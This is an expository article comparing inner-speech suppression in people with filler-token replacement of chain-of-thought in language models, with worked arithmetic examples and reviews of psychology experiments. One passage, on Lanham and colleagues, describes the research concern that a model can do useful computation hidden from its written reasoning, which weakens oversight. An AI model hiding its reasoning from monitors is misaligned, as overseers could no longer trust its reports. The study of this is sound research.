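# Blocking inner speech in people and replacing reasoning with filler tokens in language models: two tests of what words contribute to thinking

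## Removing the words while keeping the time

Inner speech is the silent talking to oneself that many people notice while they plan, read or calculate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something outwardly similar. They often write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their answers to some kinds of question. To test whether the words themselves help solve the problem, researchers have taken them away in both people and models. Psychologists ask volunteers to repeat a word or syllable aloud while they work, which hinders inner speech. This method is called articulatory suppression. Researchers on language models replace the written reasoning with text unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots, which they call filler tokens.

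The two literatures are separate. A comparison between people and models is therefore an inference across them, except where a named source makes it.

### One sum, with and without words

A person adding 36 + 47 + 28 in their head might silently say "thirty-six and forty-seven, eighty-three; and twenty-eight, a hundred and eleven". The 83 appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the person has to remember it during the second addition. According to *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, a study of Chinese schoolchildren, all mental arithmetic with intermediate results requires people to remember them in this way, and children tend to be slower and make more errors when a sum requires carrying, as both steps of this one do.

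A language model given the same sum might write "36 + 47 = 83. 83 + 28 = 111." and then answer 111. Once the 83 is in the text, the model can use it in the next step.

To block inner speech, the person says "the, the, the" aloud from when the sum appears until they answer, and has as many seconds as before. The model gets the sum, then a row of dots in place of the two written steps and about as long, then the word "Answer:", and must then give the number immediately. The prompts in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) follow this order, after five solved examples that also contain filler.

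Arithmetic suits both experiments. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines a meta-analysis of over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It finds that written reasoning helps models much more with mathematics and logic than with other tasks. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies in *Verbal interference paradigms* and concluded that inner speech probably helps people where it can plausibly serve as a workspace, as in mental arithmetic.

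Both experiments are ablations, in which the researcher removes one part of a system, leaves the rest intact, and uses the drop in performance to measure what that part contributed. The measure is reliable only if nothing else is removed. Requiring a model to answer directly after the question, or giving a person only one second to respond, would remove the words but also everything else that happens while they are produced. To preserve that time, the experiments replace the model's words with dots and the person's inner speech with a repeated syllable.

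### Inner speech

In *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychological research, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define inner speech as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". They call this definition simplistic because the experiences that fit it vary so much. Expanded inner speech keeps many of the sounds of spoken conversation and the back-and-forth between speakers. Condensed inner speech has lost most of its sound and grammar, and approaches what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as thinking in pure meanings. In Fernyhough's model, the condensed form is the default, and people expand it under stress or when a task becomes difficult. Someone adding 36, 47 and 28 may therefore talk through the whole sum, say only the subtotal, "eighty-three", or experience 83 in a barely verbal way.

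One use of inner speech is rehearsal, silently repeating something to remember it. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of remembering a security code from a text message for the few seconds it takes to complete a payment. Articulatory suppression hinders rehearsal by occupying the speech system with something else. Methods vary considerably across the 147 studies the paper covers, with participants repeating syllables, words or numbers aloud, in a whisper or silently. Suppression is the most common kind of verbal interference, a broader group of tasks that occupy language while a person does something else.

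### Tokens, passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Token boundaries are not always where a reader would expect. In the counting sequences that Brauer and colleagues used as filler, the entry "5" takes two tokens, while a dot with its space takes one. Researchers who want filler of the same length as a piece of reasoning therefore have to measure both in tokens.

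The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another step transforms the result. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and a network with this design is called a transformer. The number of layers is fixed (94 in Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba), so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) stress that a forward pass involves billions of computations but produces only one token.

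A language model can carry out several steps of a calculation within one pass. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* compares how a person and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, work out which month comes six months after August. A person may go through the names of the months in words until they reach February. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February, all in one pass and without writing anything in between.

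When a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, the text is called a chain of thought. The model adds each new token to its input and runs another pass over the longer text. By the time it starts on 83 + 28 in the example, the 83 is part of its input, as if the user had typed it. The model has also made about a dozen more passes than it would have made by answering immediately. According to *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024), a chain of m tokens adds m passes. A written chain therefore provides both a record of results and additional processing, and a rise in accuracy does not show which of them the model needed.

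Replacing written reasoning with filler tokens such as dots keeps some of the processing but removes the record of intermediate results. Each dot has its own position in every layer, where the model can process information from the question and later use the results in its answer. The dots themselves contain no information about the problem, since Baherwani and colleagues define filler as a fixed sequence that is the same for every question. Filler also cannot feed a finished result back into the first layer, as the written 83 does, which limits how many dependent steps it can support.

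Researchers in this area freely borrow terms from human thinking. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes filler tokens as uninformative in themselves but as expanding the model's effective computation. It reports that researchers who trained models with special "pause" tokens spoke of giving them "thinking time". This time is a number of token positions, whereas the time a person spends saying "the, the, the" is measured in seconds.

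### Two explanations of why words help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives two possible explanations for why a chain of thought improves a language model's performance. The model may benefit from breaking a task into parts, as a person would, or simply from the greater computation that more tokens allow.

On the first explanation, the words help because of their content. Writing "36 + 47 = 83" splits off a manageable piece of the sum and leaves the result where the next step can use it. If this is right, changing the 83 to 84 should change the answer, and replacing the whole line with dots should remove the benefit. On the second explanation, the words help because they come with extra passes, or at least extra positions, in which the network can keep working, so the words could be almost anything.

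Lanham and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They replaced the chain of thought with groups of three periods. For each question, they increased the number of groups in steps of five, from zero to the token count of the longest of 100 sampled chains. If processing alone explains the benefit, accuracy should rise with the number of groups. They were mainly interested in oversight. If a model improves with added periods, it is doing useful work that its text does not show, so its written reasoning may also leave out important steps.

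The same two explanations can be applied to people, although they come from the literature on language models and psychologists usually ask instead whether language takes part in a given task. On the content explanation, silently saying "eighty-three" keeps the number available or reminds the person which step comes next. On the other, the person would hold and combine the numbers non-verbally in the same few seconds even without the silent sentence. Suppression should therefore hurt performance more than an equally demanding task that leaves speech free if the content explanation is right, but not if the other is.

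Words could both supply content and allow more processing, in proportions that depend on the task. Both fields therefore compare three conditions to estimate how much of the difference in performance comes from each.

### Two subtractions

For models the three conditions are an immediate answer, an answer after filler tokens, and an answer after written reasoning. The total benefit of writing is the accuracy with written reasoning minus the accuracy of immediate answers. The filler condition splits this total into a filler gain and a remaining gap:

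written − immediate = (filler − immediate) + (written − filler)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40% of a set of sums when it answers immediately, 48% after a row of dots, and 90% after writing its steps. Writing the steps adds 50 points, of which the filler gain is 8 and the remaining gap is 42. This result would favor the content explanation, since most of the benefit disappears without the words. If the filler score had been 85% instead, the split would be 45 and 5, and extra processing would seem to explain nearly all of the benefit.

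The filler gain can also be negative. With an invented filler score of 37%, it would be −3 points, and the remaining gap would grow to 53 points, more than the full gain from writing. Baherwani and colleagues found that random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples. In a more typical recent result, from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on relatively easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, a filler gain of 6 points.

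For people the subtraction runs downwards from undisturbed performance. Saying "the" over and over is a nuisance whatever it does to inner speech, because the person now has two things to do. De Livio and colleagues therefore repeat an older recommendation that an undisturbed condition is not enough, and that the researcher should compare suppression with another second task of similar difficulty. Tapping is a common choice: Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recommend a non-verbal task of this sort for separating the effects on inner speech from the effects of doing two things at once. With such a control task the total loss splits into a general cost and a selective effect:

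undisturbed − suppression = (undisturbed − control) + (control − suppression)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people solve 90% of the sums undisturbed, 82% while tapping a foot, and 60% while repeating "the". Suppression lowers their accuracy by 30 points. The general effect of a second task is 90 − 82 = 8 points, and the selective effect is 82 − 60 = 22. If they had scored 62% while tapping, the general effect would be 28 points and the selective effect only 2, leaving little reason to think that inner speech mattered. Researchers who measure response times can do the same calculation with the signs reversed.

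In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, participants added numbers with and without suppression. In the low-interactivity condition, they got 56.0% of the sums right without suppression and 26.9% with it. This loss of 29.1 percentage points is very close to the 30 in the invented example. Without a control to compare them with, these two figures are as compatible with a large selective effect as with none.

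The remaining gap corresponds to the selective effect. Each is the loss that appears when the words are removed and something else takes their place, though either may reflect more than the loss of the words. The filler gain and the general cost do not correspond. The filler gain is the improvement from giving extra positions to a model that would otherwise answer at once, while the general cost is the drop in performance from giving a second task to a person who would otherwise work undisturbed. None of the psychologists' three conditions requires the person to answer at once, so their subtraction does not measure how much the time alone helps.

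## How repeating a word interferes with inner speech

The selective effect measures the contribution of inner speech only if repeating a word hinders inner speech. This is not obvious, because silent speech does not need the mouth and repeating "the" aloud takes almost no thought. The usual explanation comes from research on short-term memory, where psychologists have tested part of it closely.

### The phonological loop

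The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, into a central executive that allocates attention and two storage systems. One stores what things look like and where they are. The other, the phonological loop, stores the sounds of speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe the loop as having a passive store, in which a sound fades within one or two seconds, and a rehearsal process that refreshes the sound by planning it again as if to say it. They take this rehearsal to be inner speech or something very close to it. Words that take longer to say are harder to remember, which is consistent with people having to keep refreshing sounds before they fade.

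Speech that a person hears enters the store directly, but a reader must first turn print into sound by silently saying it. Rehearsal therefore both refreshes sounds already in the store and converts print into sound. Articulatory suppression should interfere with both, because repeating "the" keeps the speech system busy.

To test this, psychologists use the phonological similarity effect. People remember a list less well when its items sound alike, so the letters B, G, P, T, V are harder to recall in order than F, K, Q, R, Y. The effect also occurs with printed lists, even though B and T look nothing alike, so readers must have converted the letters into sounds. If suppression blocks that conversion, printed letters that rhyme should be no harder to remember than others. The effect should remain for heard letters, which need no conversion. The invented percentages below illustrate the pattern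 expected under the loop model.

| List and condition | Recall, letters that sound different | Recall, letters that sound alike | Similarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, undisturbed | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Printed, suppression | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Heard, undisturbed | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Heard, suppression | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

Experiments have largely produced this pattern. De Livio and colleagues, citing Baddeley, Lewis and Vallar (1984) and Macken, Taylor and Jones (2014), report that suppression typically eliminates the similarity effect for printed lists, but that the effect often persists for heard ones.

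This is the best evidence that suppression interferes with inner speech specifically. A general distraction would lower recall, but there is no obvious reason it would remove the effect of sound for letters that people read and not for letters that they hear. Suppression might instead make printed lists so hard that people guess whether or not the letters sound alike, which would also remove the effect. The results for heard lists make this less likely but don't rule it out, because people may find heard lists easier to begin with. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also report that a different second task, tapping out spatial patterns, impairs memory for visual and spatial material but not verbal memory.

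If an experimenter reads the sum 36 + 47 + 28 aloud while a person repeats "the", the model predicts that the three numbers will still enter the store because the person hears them. But the person has to work out the subtotal, 83, and silently say it before it can enter the store, so suppression should be as likely to keep 83 out when the sum is spoken as when it is printed. This is an inference from the model, and the similarity effect does not test it directly. Experiments on the effect use short lists that people hold for a few seconds, and a method that stops someone from silently naming letters may not stop every other kind of inner speech.

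### Other ways to occupy language

Repeating a word is one of several ways to occupy language. People can also hold verbal material in memory, for example by memorizing a string of syllables before the main task and recalling it afterward. They can shadow recorded speech, which means repeating it aloud almost as soon as they hear it. Or they can make judgments about words, such as whether two rhyme.

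These tasks probably interfere with different things. After a few seconds of repeating "the", a person hardly needs to attend to the word. Someone shadowing a news bulletin has to listen, recognize each word and speak at the same time, without knowing what comes next. Shadowing may therefore block more of language than repetition does, but it also takes more attention, so it needs a harder control task. If people hold syllables in memory instead, the researcher can score their recall to check whether they did the second task. But they might rehearse the syllables in bursts and use inner speech for the main task in between.

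De Livio and colleagues reviewed how 147 studies from the preceding ten years had carried out suppression, and found no validated standard for what participants should repeat or at what pace. Participants had repeated "la", "December", "753" and the nonword "BABATAKA", among other things, some at their own pace and others at an imposed one. Most researchers gave no prediction that would explain their choice of word, and several papers did not state the word's language or whether participants were native speakers of it.

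The choice of word to repeat could well matter. De Livio and colleagues cite evidence that speakers store familiar syllables as ready-made movements but assemble longer or less practiced words from parts. If suppression works by occupying speech planning, the easiest words to repeat may occupy it least. Repeating "ba-be-bi-bo-bu" requires more planning than repeating "the", but it also uses more working memory, so it could harm performance more for reasons unrelated to inner speech. De Livio and colleagues found no study that compared repeating long words with repeating short ones. A word such as "Monday" might also bring its meaning to mind.

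Speaking aloud adds another complication because participants hear themselves. In the loop model, heard speech enters the store directly, so saying "the" aloud both occupies the rehearsal process and fills the store with irrelevant sound. Silent repetition avoids the sound, but the experimenter cannot check what the person is repeating. A metronome helps people keep a rhythm but adds another sound.

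Many researchers use suppression only as a precaution. In studies of visual memory, for example, participants often repeat a word so that they cannot name the objects they are supposed to remember by sight. The researchers then assume that suppression works. De Livio and colleagues find that the details of the method receive the least attention in these studies.

### Finding a control that is equally hard

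In Baddeley and Hitch's terms, the general impairment from doing two tasks at once comes through the central executive, not the phonological loop. A control task accounts for that impairment only if it demands as much attention as suppression does. An easier control task leaves part of the general impairment in the estimate of the selective effect, which makes inner speech look more important than it is, and a harder one makes the estimate too small.

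Foot tapping became a popular control through studies of task switching. In these studies, people alternate between two simple judgments, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than five. The researcher measures the switch cost, which is how much slower or less accurate people are just after switching tasks. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, compared foot tapping with repeating "a-b-c" and found that suppression sharply increased the switch cost. Gade, Friedrich and Koch (2018), in *Investigating the impact of dynamic and static secondary tasks on task-switch cost*, tabulated eleven earlier papers on task switching, eight of which used foot tapping alongside suppression.

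Gade and colleagues doubt that suppression and foot tapping are equally demanding. Tapping in time with a metronome means repeating one simple movement, whereas reciting the days of the week requires producing a sequence in order. Suppression might therefore do more harm because it is more complicated, not because it uses speech. In support, they argue that the expected increase in switch cost was missing only in studies where people repeated a single word, which is about as simple as tapping.

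Their own table does not support this. They cite Bryck and Mayr (2005) as one of two papers that found no increase, but the table lists an increase in switch cost for all three of that paper's experiments, in which participants repeated "the". It also lists increases in some experiments by Saeki and Saito in which people said "da" twice a second. Complexity may well inflate the selective effect in studies that use long sequences, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

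The experiment that Gade and colleagues ran themselves is more troubling for the usual interpretation. They had 24 students judge digits by pressing foot pedals, which left both hands and mouth free for a second task. The students did four of these in turn:

- saying the nonword "duerb" once a second, in time with a metronome
- repeating a hand gesture at about the same rate
- holding a wooden spatula, with a marble taped to it, level in the mouth
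- keeping nine keys pressed down.

The four tasks separate the effect of speaking from that of using the mouth, and the effect of repeated movement from that of doing any second task. The second tasks reduced the switch cost instead of increasing it. The reduction was larger when the second task involved repeated movement, and it did not depend on whether people used the mouth or the hands. Speech therefore had no special effect on switching when the control was a well-matched gesture. This single study tested one mental ability and used explicit cues that showed which judgment to make. It does not overturn the results obtained with foot tapping, but it shows that a selective effect can depend on the choice of control.

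A more direct way to match two second tasks is to test whether they equally disrupt something people probably do without language. Nalborczyk, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues did this with visual search in *Eye-tracking control experiment*, an appendix to Nalborczyk's thesis. Twenty-four students looked for a T among Ls in a six-by-six grid and responded by moving their eyes to the left or right. They did this with no second task, while silently moving their mouths as if speaking, while tapping a foot, and while tapping a finger. Compared with having no second task, finger tapping slowed them by about 61 milliseconds, mouthing by 50 and foot tapping by 35.

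Nalborczyk and colleagues conclude that mouthing and finger tapping differ little or not at all in how demanding they are. The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't firmly establish it. The estimated difference between mouthing and foot tapping was 16 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from −17 to 46, and 46 milliseconds would be nearly as large as the entire slowdown caused by mouthing. The comparison also covers only silent mouthing during a fairly easy search. Two tasks that are equally distracting there could still differ when someone says "a-b-c" aloud during a difficult calculation. The test also assumes that visual search doesn't use inner speech, which is plausible but is the kind of question the method is meant to answer.

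Tapping has another weakness as a control when the main task is visual. Tapping out spatial patterns interferes with spatial memory, so it could impair someone who solves a puzzle by picturing it as much as suppression impairs a verbal thinker. Subtracting the effect of tapping from the effect of suppression would then give about zero, even if inner speech also helped. Tapping one foot to a beat has little spatial content, so it should be less likely to cause this problem than tapping a pattern with the fingers.

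### Whether people keep repeating the word

All of these comparisons assume that people keep up the second task. Someone adding 36, 47 and 28 might say "the" steadily until they reach 83, stop for a second to tell themselves "eighty-three", and then start again. They would be pausing when inner speech is most useful. If a study compared average scores on easy and hard sums, suppression would seem to do little harm on the hard ones, because people had partly stopped repeating the word while doing them.

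The pace matters for the same reason. A short syllable takes a fraction of a second to say, so a person repeating it once per second could fit a word of their own into the gaps. Saying "da" twice a second leaves less room, but De Livio and colleagues point out that a faster rate also uses more working memory.

If the researcher does not measure performance on the second task, the selective effect can be underestimated or overestimated. If people pause the word repetition on hard problems but keep tapping, the effect comes out too small. If they keep repeating the word because the experimenter would hear them stop, but let the tapping lapse, the control condition becomes too easy and the effect comes out too large. To tell which has happened, the researcher has to record both tasks and compare lapses on easy and hard trials.

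Some experiments monitor whether participants keep up the repetition. In the study by Gade and colleagues, participants practiced the repeated movements until they could do ten in a row without pausing. An experimenter then watched them during the main task and reminded them if they paused or lost the beat. Errors on the second task made up only 0.1% of trials, so frequent pausing cannot explain the results. Nalborczyk and colleagues filmed all participants, which can at least show that their lips were moving. Experimenters cannot make such checks when people repeat a word in their heads, so a small effect could mean either that the main task does not need inner speech or that participants soon stopped repeating the word.

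### What survives suppression

If people repeat "the" without a break, how much inner speech remains depends on what inner speech consists of, and psychologists disagree about that. On the motor simulation view, inner speech simulates speaking, including the planned movements of the lips and tongue, so it should be badly disrupted when the speech system is busy with another word. On the abstraction view, inner speech consists of only the early stages of producing speech, before any plan for articulation, so repeating "the" might leave much of it intact.

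Some evidence for simulation comes from electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* measured inner speech from muscle activity at the larynx while people did arithmetic switching tasks and were free to talk to themselves. There was more inner speech when people had to work out for themselves which operation came next. However, this method would miss an abstract form of inner speech that does not reach the muscles. De Livio and colleagues describe the muscle evidence overall as not always consistent.

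They also note proposals that combine the two views, in which inner speech ranges from rich and speech-like to condensed. Suppression should then interfere most with the expanded form and least with the condensed form, which Fernyhough takes to be the default. If he is also right that people expand their inner speech when a task gets difficult, suppression should be most effective on hard problems. But if suppression prevents people from expanding their inner speech, they may manage with the condensed form.

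Few studies have directly measured how much inner speech remains while people repeat a word aloud. Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015) did so in *The brain's conversation with itself*, as a side experiment to a brain-imaging study. Twenty people lay in a mock scanner and imagined scenes that called for silent speech, such as talking to a teacher on a visit to their old school or leaving a relative a voicemail. Afterwards they rated each scene on several scales from 0 to 100%. They then imagined the scenes again, with some changes, while repeating a day of the week aloud.

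| Average rating | Normal conditions | Articulatory suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of inner speech | 71.6% | 32.1% |
| Vividness of own voice | 71.7% | 32.8% |
| Vividness of other voices | 31.4% | 15.9% |
| Presence of visual imagery | 42.1% | 44.6% |

Ratings of inner speech fell by more than half, while ratings of visual imagery hardly changed. The imagery rating is a partial control, because distraction alone should have made the scene harder to picture too. Participants also imagined other people's voices about half as vividly, which suggests that they had been using their own speech system to do so.

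The ratings have several weaknesses. The suppression condition always came second, and participants had only 22.5 seconds per scene instead of 45. There was no tapping condition. People who are talking aloud may also assume that they cannot be talking silently, and so give low ratings. Some may have compensated with pictures, in which case a general loss of concentration might not show up in the imagery rating. Even taken at face value, a rating of 32% is well above zero, so suppression evidently did not abolish the experience of inner speech, and "hinder" describes its effect better than "block". The ratio of the two ratings (32.1 to 71.6) does not mean that 45% of inner speech survives, since nobody knows how a rating translates into an amount of inner speech.

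What remains may come from the earlier stages of producing language. A speaker first decides what to express (conceptualization), then finds words and their sounds, and holds the sounds briefly in an articulatory buffer before saying them. Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022), in *What is the interference in “verbal interference”?*, tested whether filling that buffer disturbs conceptualization. People named simple objects while holding syllables in memory, and in a second experiment they described pictures of actions. Neither experiment showed interference compared with control conditions in which the buffer was free.

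Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, and naming an object aloud differs from reasoning in silence. People also held the syllables in memory instead of repeating a word continuously. Still, the result fits the idea that verbal interference acts late in the process, on the sounds of words more than on the thoughts behind them. If the same holds for mental arithmetic, a person saying "the, the, the" can still work out that 36 and 47 make 83, and the main thing they lose is the ability to remember the 83 by repeating it. A selective effect of zero would then mean that a task does not depend on the sounds of speech, though the person might still be using language in a more abstract form that suppression does not affect.

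## What people can and cannot do while inner speech is blocked

Repeating a word does the most harm when people have to remember something they cannot see. In *Verbal interference paradigms*, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan found good evidence that inner speech helps people remind themselves what to do next, remember or sort things with obvious names, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people reason about visual patterns that are hard to name, combine different kinds of spatial information, or work out what someone else believes. They included only studies with a control, but in some the control was a different main task instead of a different second task, so those studies do not show whether the harm came from blocking inner speech or from doing any second task.

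### Remembering whether to add or subtract

Suppose someone works down a column of numbers, alternately adding and subtracting 3. The arithmetic is easy, but remembering which operation comes next is hard because nothing on the page shows it.

Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam reported seven experiments of this kind in *Working memory and the control of action* (2001). Some lists required only one operation, while others alternated between addition and subtraction. People were slower on the alternating lists. Attention-demanding second tasks impaired performance on both kinds of list, whereas articulatory suppression mainly impaired it on the alternating ones. A general distraction should have affected both, since both involve simple arithmetic. The alternating lists also require people to keep track of where they are, and suppression seems to have disrupted this.

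Emerson and Miyake ran three follow-up experiments to find out what inner speech contributes to task switching. They varied how clearly a cue showed the next operation, how hard the tasks were, and how many tasks people had to switch between. Only the clarity of the cue changed how much suppressing inner speech impaired performance.

Some of Emerson and Miyake's lists marked the next operation with a plus or minus sign, and others with a color. *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching*, which reused the design, reports that the signs reduced the harm from blocking inner speech more than the colors did. Without a cue, a person has to recall the last operation, work out the next one and keep it in mind while reading the number. Silently saying "minus" is an easy way to do this, and a printed minus sign makes it unnecessary. A color helps less, probably because the person still has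 to remember which operation it stands for. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people use inner speech to cue themselves, by calling up the sound of the next task's name.

The effect of the sign is better evidence than the comparison with foot tapping alone. People say the same thing during the main task whether or not the sign is there, so a mismatch between speaking and tapping can't explain the sign's effect. The sign also makes the main task easier overall, which could protect people from any distraction. But if suppression did harm only by taking up attention, it should also have done more harm when the tasks became harder, and Emerson and Miyake did not find that.

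Recordings from the throat muscles only partly support this account. In the first experiment of *Inner speech sustains predictable task switching*, 32 students added 3 to two-digit numbers, subtracted 3, or alternated between the two. Alternating increased muscle activity by 2.20 millivolt-milliseconds without signs and by 1.07 with them. Response times showed a reliable difference of the same kind only when the researchers kept extreme values in the analysis. In the second experiment, 23 students followed a pattern of two additions then two subtractions, and the signs had no measurable effect on their muscle activity.

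The second experiment suggests, more specifically, that people talk to themselves mostly to keep their place in a pattern of operations, whether or not they are about to switch. In a pattern of twos, half of the problems repeat the previous operation and half require a switch. Muscle activity was 1.64 millivolt-milliseconds higher on the repeats than in lists that used a single operation, and only another 0.30 higher on the switches.

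Saeki and Saito (2004), in *The role of the phonological loop in task switching performance*, found a similar effect of suppression when participants alternated between judging letters and judging numbers, again with two trials of each task at a time. Suppression slowed them more than foot tapping did, both when the task repeated and when it switched. The switch cost is the difference between response times on switch and repeat trials, so researchers who look only at that difference would miss most of such an effect.

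The cues may also explain why Gade and colleagues found that speech had no special effect compared with a hand gesture. Their participants always saw a cue, so they had little reason to talk to themselves. A study with the same gesture as the control but no cues would better test whether inner speech helps.

### Adding numbers that have disappeared

In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* (Furst and Hitch, 2000), students added pairs of three-digit numbers in their heads. For 18 students, the numbers disappeared after four seconds, about as long as it takes to read them aloud. For another 12, the numbers stayed on the screen until the student finished. Each student did some sums with no second task, some while repeating "the" once a second, and some while reciting the alphabet from a randomly chosen letter. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

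| Second task | Numbers disappeared | Numbers stayed visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Repeating "the" | 32.4% | 9.3% |
| Reciting the alphabet | 31.7% | 10.2% |

Repeating "the" doubled the errors when the numbers disappeared and made no difference when they stayed. Correct answers took five to seven seconds on average in every condition, with no reliable differences, so people did not make up for the interference by taking longer.

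The experiment had no tapping condition, so these results do not show a selective effect. The condition with visible numbers partly makes up for this, because students said "the" at the same pace while doing the same arithmetic. If the trouble had come from doing two things at once, some of it should have appeared there too. But as with the plus and minus signs, the visible version is easier in general.

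The difference between the two groups is also less certain than it looks in the table. The effect of the second task did not differ significantly between them. When Furst and Hitch combined the two speaking conditions, they found a clear effect in the group whose numbers disappeared and none in the group whose numbers stayed visible. But the visible group had only 12 students, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

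Reciting the alphabet from a random letter is more complicated than repeating "the", and Furst and Hitch expected it to cause more errors, but it caused about the same number. The complexity of what people said does not seem to have mattered much, at least for these sums. Gade and colleagues raised the concern that it might matter when people recite sequences during task switching.

Carrying made the sums harder. When the numbers disappeared, students with no second task got about 22% of one-carry sums and 26% of two-carry sums wrong. While repeating "the", they got about 35% and 54% wrong. The increase in errors was larger for two-carry sums (28 points instead of 13), but this difference was not statistically reliable.

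Other experiments by Furst and Hitch suggest that carrying depends more on attention than on speech. Students added visible numbers while alternating aloud between the alphabet and the days of the week, as in "D, Friday, E, Saturday". This did impair addition, even though students did not have to remember the numbers. The more carries a sum required, the worse students did at alternating, and a further experiment showed that this was not simply because such sums take longer. Furst and Hitch concluded that people use the phonological loop to remember the problem and the central executive to carry.

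Students wrote their answers from right to left, so once they had added the units, they could write down that digit and forget it. Apart from the carry, they had few intermediate results to remember. Someone adding 36 + 47 + 28 has to remember a subtotal, and seeing the numbers would not help with that.

Logie, Gilhooly and Wynn (1994) came closer to this situation. As Furst and Hitch describe the study, participants saw or heard a series of two-digit numbers and gave only the final total. Saying items in random order, which takes a lot of attention, did the most harm. Articulatory suppression did less, and tapping a spatial pattern caused a small impairment only when people saw the numbers. This ordering suggests that inner speech helps people keep a running total, but that attention matters more. However, the researchers had not shown that tapping was as demanding as suppression, so it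 is uncertain how much of suppression's greater effect came from blocking inner speech.

### Holding back a response and sorting by one feature

Inner speech may also help people stop themselves from doing something they have practiced. Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012), in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, tested this with 57 students. The students pressed one of four keys to follow a dot that jumped between four positions. Nobody told them that the dot followed a repeating 12-step sequence, but they learned it to some extent. When the researchers switched to another sequence, the students' responses slowed by 66 milliseconds on average.

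The researchers then told the students about the repeating pattern and asked them first to produce it, then to produce a sequence as different from it as possible. During both tasks, one group said "ba-ba-ba" in time with a metronome, another tapped a foot to it, and a third only heard it. An experimenter reminded people to keep up when necessary.

Suppression specifically impaired students' attempts to avoid the old sequence. Students who were saying "ba" reproduced more of it, while foot tapping had no such effect. They could still recognize fragments of the sequence afterward, so they had not forgotten it. Gaillard and colleagues suggest that people normally give the positions verbal labels and use them to avoid the familiar order. However, they based the idea of verbal labels on informal interviews, and each group had only 19 students.

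Gaillard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tullett and Inzlicht, in which people had to respond to one signal but not to another. People responded to the wrong signal more often while repeating "computer" than while drawing circles with their weaker hand. The difference was greater in a version of the task that also required switching. Drawing circles with the weaker hand takes some concentration, so the objection that the control task is too easy is weaker here than it is for foot tapping.

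The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires people to hold back a response and remember a rule. They sort cards by color, shape or number, and must work out the rule from being told whether each choice was right. After a run of correct choices, the rule changes without warning. Dunbar and Sussman (1995) found that suppression made people more likely to keep using the old rule after the first change, and that a non-verbal second task did not. Gaillard and colleagues take this to mean that people lose track of the rules when they cannot talk to themselves. A person who silently says "color" has a specific rule to drop when the experimenter says "wrong".

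Words may help with sorting even when people know the rule. Lupyan (2009) asked people to pick the odd one out of a set, either by a single feature such as color or size, or by which things belong together in everyday life. To choose by color among a cherry, a brick and a lemon, people have to ignore that the cherry and lemon are both fruit. A verbal second task impaired sorting by a single feature but not sorting by everyday association. In a control experiment, a visuospatial second task did not produce this pattern.

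Lupyan's explanation is that a word such as "red" picks out one feature and leaves out the rest, so naming the feature helps people attend to it. This differs from using words to remember something, since the objects can stay in view. It also means that suppression and other verbal tasks could affect what people notice as well as what they remember. Lupyan points out that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, often have the same difficulty with single features. But isolating a feature may simply be harder than recognizing an everyday association, and the visuospatial task may have been less demanding than the verbal one.

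### Finding the right corner

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) made a much stronger claim about the role of language. They showed adults an object in one corner of a small rectangular room, had them turn around with their eyes covered until they lost their bearings, and then asked them to find the corner again. In a plain room, people cannot do this reliably because diagonally opposite corners look the same. Both might have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. If one wall is a different color, people can use it to tell the two corners apart.

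Adults normally used the colored wall to find the correct corner. When they had to shadow recorded speech, they searched that corner and the opposite one about equally often, as if they had not noticed the color. Young children and rats had made the same error. When adults clapped along to a rhythm instead of shadowing speech, they still used the colored wall. The researchers therefore proposed that people need language to combine the shape of a room with its color, in a thought such as "left of the blue wall".

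Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) repeated the experiment with three changes. First, they told people beforehand what they would have to do, and shadowing no longer stopped them from using the colored wall, though it still did when people weren't expecting the test. Second, they gave some people a demanding spatial task instead of shadowing, and this task interfered with using the wall at least as much. Third, they used a larger room, where neither task stopped people from using the wall.

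Each of these results is hard to reconcile with the claim that people need language to combine color and shape. If they did, it should not matter whether they had been told about the test or how large the room was. Shadowing probably distracted people from a wall they had no particular reason to notice, and clapping was not distracting enough to have this effect.

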